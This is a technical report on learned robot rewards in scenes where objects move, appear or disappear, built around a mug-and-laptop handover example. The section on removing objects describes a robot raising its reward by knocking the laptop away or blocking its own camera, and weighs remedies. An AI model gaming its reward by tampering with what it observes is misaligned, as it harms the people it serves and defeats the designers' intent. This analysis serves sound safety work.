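# Learned rewards in scenes where objects appear, disappear or move during a task

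## What does a learned reward assume about the objects in a scene?

Reward learning methods let a robot infer what a person wants from how the person behaves, so no engineer has to write the goal down by hand. The data may be demonstrations of a task, physical corrections of the robot's motion, or choices between two motions. The result is a learned reward, a function that scores states of the world or whole motions by how well they match what the person wants. The ground-truth reward is the one the person actually holds, or the one an experimenter gives to a simulated person. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises that reward.

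A learned reward is appealing partly because it should still work outside the scene in which the robot learned it. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue that even a slight change in the environment can make copied behavior unusable, whereas a reward carries over and at most needs extending to new states. That argument holds only if the robot can still compute the reward correctly after the change, which depends on how the calculation uses the objects in the scene.

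The example throughout is a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table, with a laptop on the table and a person nearby waiting for the mug. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) used this handover task in simulation and on a real arm, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy et al., 2021) had earlier used an arm carrying a coffee mug as its running example. In this report's version, the person wants the mug kept upright and well away from the laptop, and somebody moves the laptop halfway through the task.

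A robot can competently pursue the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed position and, when the coin was elsewhere, navigated skilfully to the wrong place. This was a failure of a trained policy, not of a reward learned from people. Whether learned rewards lead to similar failures is largely untested, and Hwang and colleagues list dynamic environments among the extensions still to be tried.

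### From a scene to a score

A state is a description of the robot and its surroundings at one instant. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action. Every scene has them, even one where only the arm moves, so the term does not mean that the scene is "dynamic" in the everyday sense. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states from the start of the task to its end. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. The policy and the reward can be wrong independently of each other, so a robot that moves clumsily may still have a correct reward.

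A feature is a measurable quantity used to compute the reward. Hwang and colleagues' experiments used five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. A feature's weight determines how much it raises or lowers the reward. Each simulated person gave every feature a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where all five weights are zero.

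With features φ and weights θ, the linear form of the reward is

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory. Losey and colleagues use this form. Hwang and colleagues learn a neural network in its place, but they too add up the scores of single states.

In an invented example, the mug can take two paths past the laptop, each with three recorded states. All lengths are in tens of centimetres. On the direct path, the mug is 4, 1 and 4 from the laptop and travels 7.7. On the detour, it is 4, 3 and 4 from the laptop and travels 8.7. A person who puts a weight of +1 on distance from the laptop, summed over the three states, and −0.5 on path length scores the direct path at 9 − 3.85 = 5.15 and the detour at 11 − 4.35 = 6.65, so they prefer the detour.

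This arithmetic still works if the laptop moves. If someone pushes it 20 cm further from the direct path just before the mug passes, the three distances become 4, 3 and 4.9, and the same arm motion now scores 8.05. The robot will get that answer as long as it uses the laptop's position at each instant. The assumption of a still scene comes from the behaviour from which the robot learns the weights and from the way it records the objects.

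### From behaviour to weights

The robot sees what the person does and has to work back to θ. The most common model for this is maximum-entropy IRL, which gives each trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

p(τ | θ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all alternative trajectories τ′

The model treats the person as noisily rational, which means they are more likely to choose good trajectories than bad ones but sometimes choose bad ones. The model's name comes from a derivation that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) set out in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. The exponential one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond matching those averages.

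The normaliser Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines it as a sum, or for continuous motion an integral, over every trajectory that starts from the same state. Much of the inference depends on comparing the demonstrations with these other trajectories. A demonstration that passes 30 cm from the laptop is evidence of care for the laptop only because shorter paths passed closer and the person did not take them. The fitting procedure makes the same comparison for each feature. To raise the likelihood of the demonstrations, the learner changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the feature's total in the demonstrations and the total expected under the current weights. If people keep the mug further from the laptop than expected, the weight on that distance goes up.

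A feature with the same total on every alternative cancels out of the fraction, so the demonstrations leave its weight undetermined. This can easily happen in a scene where little varies. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) include features that stay constant in training, or that the layout makes hard to exercise, among the causes of what they call underspecification. The robot then cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or never had a chance to show that they do. More generally, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain a set of demonstrations.

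Researchers cannot list every alternative trajectory, so Hwang and colleagues approximate the full set with a weighted sample, a method called importance sampling. For a given layout and pair of endpoints, they simulate trajectories by adding random noise to the arm's shortest path, so only the arm's motion varies. The formula above also holds only in deterministic environments, where the current state and action completely determine the next state, as Gammelli and colleagues point out. When the next state also depends on chance, the formula must include the product of the transition probabilities at each step. This matters when other people can touch the objects, since someone may or may not slide a laptop away.

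When the data are choices between two trajectories, the set of alternatives shrinks to those two. In the notation of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the probability that the person picks the first is

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

where β says how consistently the person follows their own reward. With β = 1, the person in the example above would choose the detour over the direct path about 82 per cent of the time.

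Corrections fall between demonstrations and comparisons. Losey and colleagues take a push on the robot's arm to mean that the person prefers the pushed path to the planned one, and they change each feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between the two paths. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) explains why this can mislead: dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have meant any of these.

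### A slot for every object

The robot needs the laptop's position to compute a distance to it. Losey and colleagues left objects out of the state. Their state holds the arm's joint positions and velocities, and only the robot's torques and the person's push on the arm change it. A table or an obstacle can therefore enter the reward only as a constant inside a feature.

Hwang and colleagues include the objects in the state, which is a list of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's and one for the height of the table. The laptop always occupies numbers 16 to 18. A fixed place like this, reserved for one object, is an object slot. A whole trajectory is 21 of these lists, one per time step. When the researchers described the format to a language model, they labelled the last seven numbers "Fixed positions".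 Ngui and colleagues report that an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, also takes in the robot's state and the coordinates of each object as a single vector.

A designer who lays out the state in this way takes several things for granted.

- The set of objects is known beforehand. The 19 numbers have room for one person, one laptop and one table, and no value among them means "absent".
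- Identities are stable. Whatever the perception system writes into numbers 16 to 18 has to be the same laptop at every step.
- Positions are correct and up to date. A simulator can supply them exactly, but a camera may not. Arora and Doshi write perfect observation of the trajectories into their formal definition of IRL. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, assumed symbolic descriptions of objects and scenes, and they warn that noisy descriptions might cause failures they had not explored.
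- Somebody has chosen the features in advance. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, put the standard set-up plainly: the robot receives φ and must learn θ. (They go on to propose a method that needs no predefined features.) Merker and colleagues likewise take a set of candidate features as given.

The choice of features is the hardest of these to check in a single scene. Amin and colleagues describe a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. While the laptop is the only such object on the table, both readings give every trajectory the same score. Once someone puts down a phone, the scores differ for trajectories that carry the cup close to it.

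### Kinds of change

None of these assumptions requires the laptop to be in the same place in every scene. Hwang and colleagues sampled 20 arrangements of the objects for training and tested the learned reward on new ones. Amin and colleagues kept the reward and its features frozen while varying the placement and type of objects between test trajectories, using more than 50 objects absent from training. Both experiments test the learned reward directly, but the changes they study occur at reset, before the robot's first action. In a mid-task change, an object moves, appears or disappears after the robot has begun to act.

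*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot policies, gives the clearest account of why the timing of a scene change matters. The researchers observe that robustness tests in simulation often set the outside conditions at reset and keep them fixed. After a mid-task change, a robot has to continue from a position it reached by acting on the old scene, and it may still be executing movements it queued before the change. The researchers ran fourteen policies on pairs of episodes with identical actions up to a chosen moment, then altered the scene in one of each pair. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. These policies choose actions directly from what they observe, so the result doesn't show whether a learned reward would have scored the altered scenes correctly.

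In a state with slots for objects, an object that moves already has a slot, and the numbers in it have to change. The object may jump once, as when Zhang and colleagues relocate the target of a reach, or it may keep moving throughout the approach. In *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026), target objects travel back and forth, along curves or in zigzags at 9 cm per second while the robot tries to reach them. An object that appears has no slot unless the designer kept a spare, and an object that disappears leaves a slot with nothing to put in it. Of the eight kinds of event in LIBERO-MAX, two relocate an object, two add objects and none removes one. The other four change the camera view, the lighting, the sensor noise or the visual theme.

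The robot should respond to such a change only if the object is relevant, meaning that its position or presence affects the ground-truth reward. For the person waiting for coffee, the laptop is relevant but a pencil probably is not.

An object may also vanish from view without leaving the scene. If a colleague carries the laptop out of the room, the person no longer has a reason to want the mug kept away from that part of the table. If the arm is blocking the camera's view of the laptop, the person still has that reason, although the camera image may look much the same. The perception system has to distinguish these cases, and its errors limit how accurate the reward can be. The camera shift in LIBERO-MAX is a related case, in which the view changes but the objects don't move.

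The cause of a change matters too. *DynaForge* (2026), a method for generating demonstrations with moving objects, specifies the initial scene separately from the "exogenous object dynamics", meaning object motion that the robot doesn't cause. Its formal model lets the transition dynamics vary with these conditions but uses the same task reward for all of them. If the arm itself knocks the laptop, however, the robot caused the new position, and the person may well count it against the robot. If the person pulls the laptop out of the mug's way, the move may even be evidence of what the person wants, unlike a push from the arm.

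## How does a learned reward fail when objects move, appear or disappear?

Suppose the robot has correctly learned that the person waiting for coffee wants the mug kept at least half a metre from the laptop. For each recorded position of the mug, the penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − d)

where d is the distance in metres from the mug to the laptop. The penalty is 0.4 at 10 cm and zero from 50 cm outwards. A path's score is the sum of its penalties with a minus sign in front, and when two paths tie, the person prefers the shorter one.

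The robot's base is at (0, 0), with the first coordinate measured along the table and the second measured away from the robot. The mug starts at (−0.6, 0.4), and the person takes it at (0.6, 0.4). An inner path through (0, 0.3) is 1.22 m long, and an outer path through (0, 0.8) is 1.44 m long. The laptop is at (0, 0.7). If the robot records each path at its two ends and its midpoint, only the midpoint is close enough to the laptop to affect the score. The midpoint is 40 cm from the laptop on the inner path, which scores −0.1, and 10 cm from it on the outer path, which scores −0.4, so the robot sets off along the inner path.

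Each row below shows a separate change to the original scene, made while the mug can still go either way. The results are calculated, not measured in experiments.

| Change after the robot has started | Correct scores (inner, outer) | Robot's scores (inner, outer) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop moves to (0, 0.2), robot uses its old position | −0.4, 0 | −0.1, −0.4 | Stays on the inner path, 10 cm from the laptop |
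| Somebody removes the laptop, zeros fill its slot | 0, 0 | −0.2, 0 | Takes the outer path, 22 cm longer |
| A second laptop arrives at (0, 0.3) | −0.6, −0.4 | −0.1, −0.4 | Carries the mug over the second laptop |
| A phone arrives at (0, 0.3) | −0.6, −0.4 | −0.1, −0.4 | Carries the mug over the phone |
| The laptop swaps slots with a paper notebook at (0, 0.2) | −0.1, −0.4 | −0.4, 0 | Takes the outer path, 10 cm from the laptop |
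| Laptop moves to (0, −0.4), beyond a neural reward's training range | 0, 0 | +1.2, +1.7 | Takes the outer path, 22 cm longer |

### The laptop moves or leaves

A robot can keep using a laptop's old position for two reasons. The position may be a constant inside the feature, as in Losey and colleagues' set-up, so camera updates don't change it. The remedy is to change the representation so that the position is an input. If the state already includes the laptop's position, the value may be out of date because the robot looked at the table only once, before it started. That robot needs to perceive the laptop's position again at every step.

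When somebody takes the laptop away, detecting objects again doesn't help. The camera correctly finds no laptop, but the slot for its position still needs three numbers. If the software writes zeros, the penalty applies as if the laptop were at the robot's base. Farama Foundation's *Observations*, part of the documentation for the driving simulator HighwayEnv, describes the same problem. The simulator lists a fixed number of vehicles and fills unused rows with zeros. An empty row would then look like a vehicle at zero offset, so the simulator offers an extra number, "presence", which is 1 for a real vehicle and 0 for a placeholder.

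The phantom's position depends on the coordinates. If the robot measures positions from the mug, zeros put the phantom at the mug, and it moves with the mug. Every recorded position then lowers the score by 0.5, so both paths score −1.5. This doesn't affect the choice between them, but the robot scores higher by finishing in fewer steps. Normalising the inputs also moves the phantom. In the forum thread *Default observation values for non present features*, a user of CommonRoad, a set of tools for planning vehicle motion, noticed that missing neighbours had constant non-zero values, which differed between trained models. These values corresponded to zero on each model's normalised scale. If normalising subtracts the training average, zeros put the phantom laptop at the average laptop position from training, which could be the middle of the table.

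A presence number solves this if the reward multiplies the laptop's penalty by it. A neural reward would have to learn that rule from scenes with and without a laptop, because it can't learn the number's effect if the number is always 1 in training. Another option is to record a missing object as very far away. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave any missing type of object a constant distance larger than any real distance in their grid. This suits a penalty that stops at 50 cm. But a reward that grows with distance, like the one in the first section, would give the robot a large bonus at every step when no laptop is detected, even if the robot had only blocked its own camera's view.

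### Something new arrives

If the robot's representation has room for only one laptop, the robot either leaves out a second laptop or replaces the first with it, so the reward ignores one of them. A representation that can hold any number of laptops fixes this. The robot also needs a rule for combining their penalties, but here the outer path is better whether it adds the penalties or counts only the nearest laptop.

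A reward computed from images has no object slots, but extra objects can still make it inaccurate. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network trained by regression on a small simulated environment. On ordinary transitions, its output closely matched the true reward. The researchers then gave the network hand-built states directly. When they added many goal objects, the network returned a negative value where the correct reward was 1. No policy was involved, so this is clear evidence of a fault in the reward itself.

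The phone has the same scores in the table as the second laptop but poses a different problem. The robot may have the phone's exact position, but no term in the reward uses it. The reward needs a new feature, such as the distance to the nearest object that water can damage, rather than support for more laptops or a better camera. The robot also needs a way to decide which objects water can damage.

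The missing feature reflects a spurious correlation in the training scenes, as in Amin and colleagues' laptop example. They also describe a separate fault, in which a reward may be right about everything in training and still give arbitrary values to unfamiliar objects. For example, *RoboScape-R* (2025) reports that when tests replaced a green bell pepper with garlic, a reward module that had not been trained on the new scene gave a "meaningless reward". The paper's comparison of rewards relied partly on policies trained with each one, so it is less direct than the test with hand-built states.

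### Two objects trade places

In the swap, the objects stay still, but the perception system puts the notebook's position in the laptop's slot and vice versa. The robot then stays well away from the notebook and brings the coffee within 10 cm of the laptop. Reading the camera more often doesn't help if the labels stay wrong. The robot needs perception that keeps track of which object is which, for example by checking appearance again after one object has passed behind another.

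A learned reward may also fail when objects are labelled correctly but listed in a different order. Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this sensitivity to order as a possible reason why policies trained on HighwayEnv's vehicle list underperform. An ordinary network can produce a different output when the same traffic is listed in another order. The FAQ suggests using a network whose output doesn't depend on order, or replacing the list with an image. This evidence is about policies, but a neural reward that reads the same list would have the same weakness. A network that ignores order would still not correct a wrong label, so a notebook labelled "laptop" would get the laptop's penalty.

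### Positions outside the training range

The formula max(0, 0.5 − d) works at any distance, but a neural network fitted to examples of it may not. Suppose the mug was within 40 cm of the laptop in every training example. In that range the penalty is the straight line 0.5 − d, so the examples don't show that it stays at zero beyond 50 cm. If the network continues the line, the penalty at 70 cm is −0.2, which is a bonus. When somebody moves the laptop to a shelf behind the robot, both paths are safe, but the robot takes the longer one because that path gives a larger bonus.

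Theory predicts that a common kind of network will continue the line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin outside the training range. In their experiments, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside that range, and straight lines fitted them with an R² above 0.99.

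The same work shows that a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data vary in every direction. When the researchers restricted the data, in one case by holding a single input constant, the errors outside the training range became much larger. The same problem could arise with a laptop that never moves during training, because its coordinates are constant inputs.

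*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network with smoother GELU units also diverged on both sides of its training range, although the shape of a single unit suggests that it would flatten on one side. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found instead that predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess without seeing the input. A reward that did this would give the robot no reason to avoid a laptop in an unfamiliar place. None of these results comes from a reward learned from people, so designers have to measure how their own reward network behaves. The remedy is to collect more data, with the laptop in more places, or to use a distance feature that levels off at 50 cm.

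### Rewards that peak around the demonstrations

The networks discussed so far had correct penalties to imitate, but a network that learns from demonstrations has only the person's behaviour. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that maximum-entropy IRL then produces rewards that transfer badly. The method raises the reward along the demonstrations and lowers it on the alternatives in the normaliser, which the robot usually samples from its current policy. A flexible network can do both by assigning high reward along the demonstrated paths and low reward everywhere else. Such a reward is enough to reproduce the demonstrations, but it gives little guidance to a robot that starts away from those paths.

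The argument applies to rewards without hand-designed features. A reward computed only from the distance to the laptop can't form such a ridge, because all positions equally far from the laptop get the same score. Designed features therefore protect against this fault, but a reward that uses only the distance to the laptop also ignores the phone.

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. The robot improves its policy a little using the current reward, then compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's. It adjusts the reward's parameters ψ to reduce

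L(ψ) = E[(π(s; θ(ψ)) − a)²]

where s and a are a state and action from the demonstrations, and θ(ψ) are the policy's parameters after the update. The policy explores beyond the demonstrations as it learns, so the reward has to be useful there too.

The first test had a point moving across a plane to a goal at the centre, with four demonstrations of five steps each. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward around the goal. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a maximum-entropy method that trains a network to tell demonstrated behaviour from the robot's own, learned an X-shaped reward along the four demonstrated paths. The researchers then froze each reward and trained new policies from starting points that didn't overlap with the old ones. The average squared final distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL and 0.53 with AIRL, but the AIRL figure had a standard error of 0.78 over three runs. With three times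 as much training, AIRL's policy reached 0.08. AIRL's reward was highest near the goal, and its main fault was that it lacked a slope leading there.

In the second test, a simulated Fetch robot arm reached for a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a 20 cm cube, and the tests drew goals from larger cubes. The columns give success rates, with "reward" for policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward and "policy" for the original policy without further training.

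| Goals in the test | BC-IRL, reward | AIRL, reward | BC-IRL, policy | AIRL, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 40 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 55 cm cube | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 55 cm cube, training region excluded | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

In the largest cube, AIRL's reward did no better than its old policy, so it had lost the advantage that Arora and Doshi expect of learned rewards. In a separate comparison, more demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. AIRL succeeded 42 per cent of the time with five and 38 per cent with 100. For more data to help, it has to cover new positions.

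It is less clear whether the maximum-entropy objective is to blame. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that rewards from modern deep IRL methods often fail to train a good new policy even in the original environment. They point to a computational shortcut: modern methods update the policy only slightly after each change to the reward, while classical methods optimise it fully. The final reward may therefore work only for the policy trained alongside it. They add that the usual objective can't distinguish a reward that guides the policy towards the goal from one that doesn't, which fits AIRL's slow success in the point task.

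Some of Szot and colleagues' figures support this reading. Exact maximum-entropy IRL ended at 0.30 from the old starting points and 0.36 from the new ones, so most of its problem existed before anything changed. When the researchers added an obstacle to the point task, maximum-entropy IRL scored 0.83 from new starting points and BC-IRL scored 0.79. The arm results are better evidence that the change itself caused the failure, because policies trained with AIRL's reward reached 96 per cent success on the original goals. But every change in these experiments happened at reset, and each new policy had a full training run to adjust to it.

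Later work finds the same weakness in other kinds of reward. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) examines rewards that estimate how close a state is to the goal. Training pushes these estimates towards zero for states the robot explores outside the demonstrations, including states on shorter routes. In the mug scene, removing the laptop can open such a route. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, trained one network to recognise expert behaviour across related tasks and a second to estimate how many steps the robot is from a state an expert would visit. Policies trained on the combined reward averaged 81.2 per cent success across tasks with varied layouts, 24.7 percentage points above the best alternative for each task. The second network keeps learning while the robot practises in the new setting, so this does not test a frozen reward.

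In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested learned rewards on a real robot arm opening a box. They learned the rewards from images, moved the box, and then gave the robot 30 minutes to learn a policy using the same rewards. With an earlier learned reward, ReWiND, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts after the box was moved 5 cm in each direction, and in none after 10 cm. With their own method, FLORA, it succeeded in all 20 attempts after the 5 cm shift and in 19 after the 10 cm shift. FLORA tracks points on the relevant objects and scores progress with a short program that uses the objects' relative positions.

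Success rates like these measure a reward indirectly, through a policy. The researchers also tested the rewards directly in simulation, comparing each reward's ranking of successful, partly successful and random trajectories with the simulator's ranking. After a 40 cm shift in the starting positions, FLORA's rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.57 and ReWiND's from 0.53 to 0.40. Relative positions helped, but they did not prevent the drop. FLORA locates the relevant objects in the first image of an episode and then tracks them. It could therefore follow a box that somebody pushes mid-task, as long as the tracking works, but it would have no points on an object that appears later. The experiments tested neither case.

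Grid-world results support the same conclusion. Rusu and colleagues changed the objects' positions between environments, kept their number fixed, and measured how much true reward the robot lost by following the learned one. Their reward depends on a curved-space distance between the scene's features and a learned point, which lets it represent combinations such as "near this object, but only if that one is also near". The robot lost less true reward with it than with a linear or neural reward, even though all three received the same distances to objects.

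### Wrong reward, wrong positions or old plan?

When a robot carries a mug 10 cm from a laptop that has just moved, the learned reward may be wrong, or it may be right but using the wrong object positions. The reward and positions may also both be right, with the arm still following a plan made before the laptop moved. The mug's path alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

You can use a log of the run to tell the three apart. These steps apply, in order, to the moment just after the change and the paths still open to the mug.

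1. Score the paths with the learned reward, using the objects' true positions from the simulator or a tape measure. If the reward prefers a different path from the person, the reward is at fault.
2. If it passes, score the paths again with the positions the robot had recorded at that moment. If the preference is now wrong, perception is at fault.
3. If both preferences are right, make a new plan from the mug's current position. If the new plan takes the right path, the old plan was at fault. If it doesn't, the planner is failing to find the best path.

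For the laptop that moves to (0, 0.2), where the person wants the outer path, the results would be:

| Fault | Scores with true positions (inner, outer) | Scores with recorded positions (inner, outer) | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's position fixed inside the feature | −0.1, −0.4 | −0.1, −0.4 | Inner |
| Old position in the laptop's slot | −0.4, 0 | −0.1, −0.4 | Inner |
| Plan made before the change | −0.4, 0 | −0.4, 0 | Outer |

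Planning more often fixes only the last of these problems, and a faster camera fixes only the second. If the true scene can't be entered into the reward, as when there are two laptops but only one slot, the check ends at the first step because the fault is in the reward's representation. The phantom laptop is also a fault of representation, because the robot was right that the laptop had gone.

A learned reward can pass the check in a single scene by luck, so the check is worth repeating with the objects in several places. If the notebook in the swap had been at (0, 0.9), the robot would have scored the inner path 0 and the outer path −0.4. It would have chosen the correct path while avoiding the wrong object.

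## How can a reward be defined when the number of objects varies?

A reward with a single laptop slot has no correct input when the table holds two laptops or none. The robot can instead keep a collection of the objects it currently detects, score each one with the same function and combine the scores into one number. The function then stays the same when objects join or leave the collection.

### One function for every object

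Let x₁ to xₙ describe the n objects on the table, each by its type and position, and let m be the position of the mug. The simplest reward of this kind is

R = −[p(m, x₁) + p(m, x₂) + … + p(m, xₙ)]

For a laptop, p is the penalty from the previous section, max(0, 0.5 − d), and for a paper notebook it is zero. Adding a second laptop adds a term to the total, and removing a laptop removes its term, so there are no empty slots to fill with zeros. The order in which the robot lists the objects doesn't affect the total.

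Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, describe a more general form, which takes its name from a family of neural networks called Deep Sets:

R = ρ(h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ))

The shared function h turns each object's description, here combined with the mug's position, into a list of numbers. The robot adds up these lists, and a second function ρ turns the total into a reward. If h gives only the penalty and ρ flips the sign of the total, the result is the formula above. If h gives the penalty and the number 1, the totals are the summed penalty and the object count, and ρ can divide the first by the second to get the mean penalty. Other operations that ignore order, such as the maximum, can replace the addition.

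All laptops share one function, so a laptop that appears mid-task immediately gets a suitable penalty. If an object is of an unfamiliar type, such as the phone, the robot still has to relate it to a known type.

### Sum, mean or maximum

Suppose one laptop is 0.1 m from the mug, which gives a penalty of 0.4, and another is 0.4 m away, which gives a penalty of 0.1. The table shows the combined penalty for one recorded state, first for this scene and then after each separate change to it.

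| Scene | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops at 0.1 m and 0.4 m | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A third laptop arrives at 0.45 m | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| A pencil arrives, with no penalty | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| The nearer laptop leaves | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The farther laptop leaves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both laptops leave | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

If the penalty is the mean over objects, it can fall when another object is put at risk. Adding a third laptop, for example, lowers it from 0.25 to about 0.18. The mean and the maximum also need a special rule for an empty table, presumably a penalty of zero.

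The mean's fault is hard to notice while the number of objects stays fixed. The mean is then the sum divided by a constant, so both rank paths the same way if only the laptops matter. They can disagree once another feature counts. Suppose a detour avoids a laptop penalty of 0.2 but adds a path-length penalty of 0.11. With only the laptop on the table, the robot takes the detour. If somebody puts down a pencil, the mean laptop penalty falls to 0.1, and the robot takes the short path past the laptop.

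If every training scene has the same number of objects, demonstrations can't show whether the reward should use a sum or a mean over objects. With two laptops in each scene, a sum with weight w and a mean with weight 2w give every trajectory the same reward. In a new scene with four laptops, the mean version penalises the same motion half as much as the sum version. Either the training scenes have to vary in their number of objects, or the designer has to choose between the sum and the mean.

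The sum and the maximum can rank paths differently even when the number of objects is fixed. Suppose one path passes 0.1 m from a single laptop and another passes 0.3 m from each of three laptops. The summed penalties are 0.4 and 0.6, which favors the first path, but the maximum penalties are 0.4 and 0.2, which favors the second. The sum suits a person who sees each laptop as a separate possible loss, while the maximum suits someone who cares only about the closest approach.

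### The gain from removing an object

When the laptop 0.1 m from the mug disappears, the summed penalty falls by 0.4 in every recorded state where the mug stays at that spot, so the total reward rises by 4 over ten such states. This is correct if the owner has carried the laptop away. But the reward rises by the same amount if the robot pushes the laptop off the table, or if its arm blocks the camera's view and the laptop is dropped from the collection.

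The size of this gain depends on how the penalties are combined. Removing the nearer laptop lowers the penalty by 0.3 per state under the maximum and by 0.15 under the mean. The reduction under the maximum can be much smaller. If the second laptop is 0.12 m from the mug, the penalty falls only from 0.40 to 0.38. The mean also creates an incentive to add harmless objects, since they lower the average. Bringing eight pencils into view would cut the original mean penalty from 0.25 to 0.05.

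These gains follow from the arithmetic, but whether a robot would pursue them depends on how it chooses its actions. A planner that assumes only the arm can move never predicts that the laptop will move. A policy that learns by trial and error doesn't need that prediction, because it may knock the laptop away by accident, get a better score and learn to do it again.

One remedy is to penalize the robot for moving objects. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) studied rearranging shapes in a two-dimensional simulation and subtracted 0.02 for every unit of distance an object moved. A movement penalty that small would not protect the laptop. Pushing the laptop s metres can lower its proximity penalty by up to s in each recorded state, so if the mug spends k states nearby, the movement penalty has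 to exceed k per metre. A penalty that high would also discourage a robot from clearing a table when asked. If the penalty also covers movements by people, the robot can avoid it by holding the laptop in place when its owner reaches for it, so the robot needs to track who moved each object.

Memory can keep the robot from gaining reward by blocking the camera. The robot keeps a hidden laptop in the collection at its last known position until it sees that the spot is empty. As a result, it may keep avoiding a laptop that somebody took away while the view was blocked. Memory also doesn't stop the robot from pushing the laptop in plain sight.

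A planner can instead score every candidate motion against the objects as they are now, and update the set of objects only between plans. A motion then can't score better by removing a laptop. But the planner also can't predict an accidental knock, and this approach doesn't help with a policy that learns from the scores it receives after the laptop is gone.

A stricter rule ends the task when an object leaves. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues, 2026) applied it to robots that arrange cubes, ending an episode if a cube left the workspace. The paper's hand-written reward includes a term at every step proportional to the fraction of cubes in place. Without some safeguard, losing a misplaced cube could raise that fraction from nine out of ten to nine out of nine. In the mug scene, however, the same rule would end the task whenever the owner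 picked up the laptop.

### Object clusters in a smart home

An early method for learning rewards while objects appear and disappear relied on clusters of related object histories. Li and Meng (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home*, wanted a robot to learn how a resident likes the home and adjust it to match. They record each object's state over time as a chain with a start and an end, so objects can appear and disappear. The robot measures how strongly the chains are correlated and groups related ones into clusters.

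The reward can be defined over clusters of related objects. It is linear, R(S) = w·φ(S), where S is the state of the home and each feature in φ stands for one combination of cluster states. A new object joins an existing cluster if it is related to it, and an object that disappears drops out of its cluster. The designer therefore doesn't have to rebuild the reward after each change, though an object unrelated to every cluster may need new features.

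The resident's behaviour supplies the training labels. If the resident comes in and changes nothing, the robot treats the preceding states as agreeable. If the resident changes something, the robot treats them as disagreeable. It then looks for the weights that separate the two kinds by the widest margin t:

maximise t, subject to w·μ₁ ≥ w·μ₂ + t and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected feature totals for agreeable and disagreeable changes.

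Li and Meng tested this on temperature control with a small wheeled robot. They tracked eight states: four weather readings, the door, the air-conditioner switches, the indoor temperature and whether a person was present. The robot grouped them into five clusters, which produced 648 features. It recorded the home every 30 minutes for seven days, and each day the researchers added the resident's corrections to the training data.

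The researchers measured the reward and the robot's choices separately. The learned reward judged states slightly more accurately than a baseline that memorised agreeable states, and the method chose actions much more accurately. Its accuracy improved when they included more objects, but sometimes fell in new conditions, such as rain on the third day. The robot had no arm, so the researchers simulated its actions.

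The researchers added the door and the thermometer between experiments, so these results don't test a change in the number of objects during a task. Correlation would also work poorly in the mug scene. A laptop that has just arrived has no history to compare with other chains, and a laptop and a phone that both lie still all week show no shared variation, even though coffee would ruin either. The number of features is another limit, since a sixth cluster with three possible states would triple it to 1,944. The researchers call their features inefficient for a home with 1,000 chains.

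### Rewards built from relations

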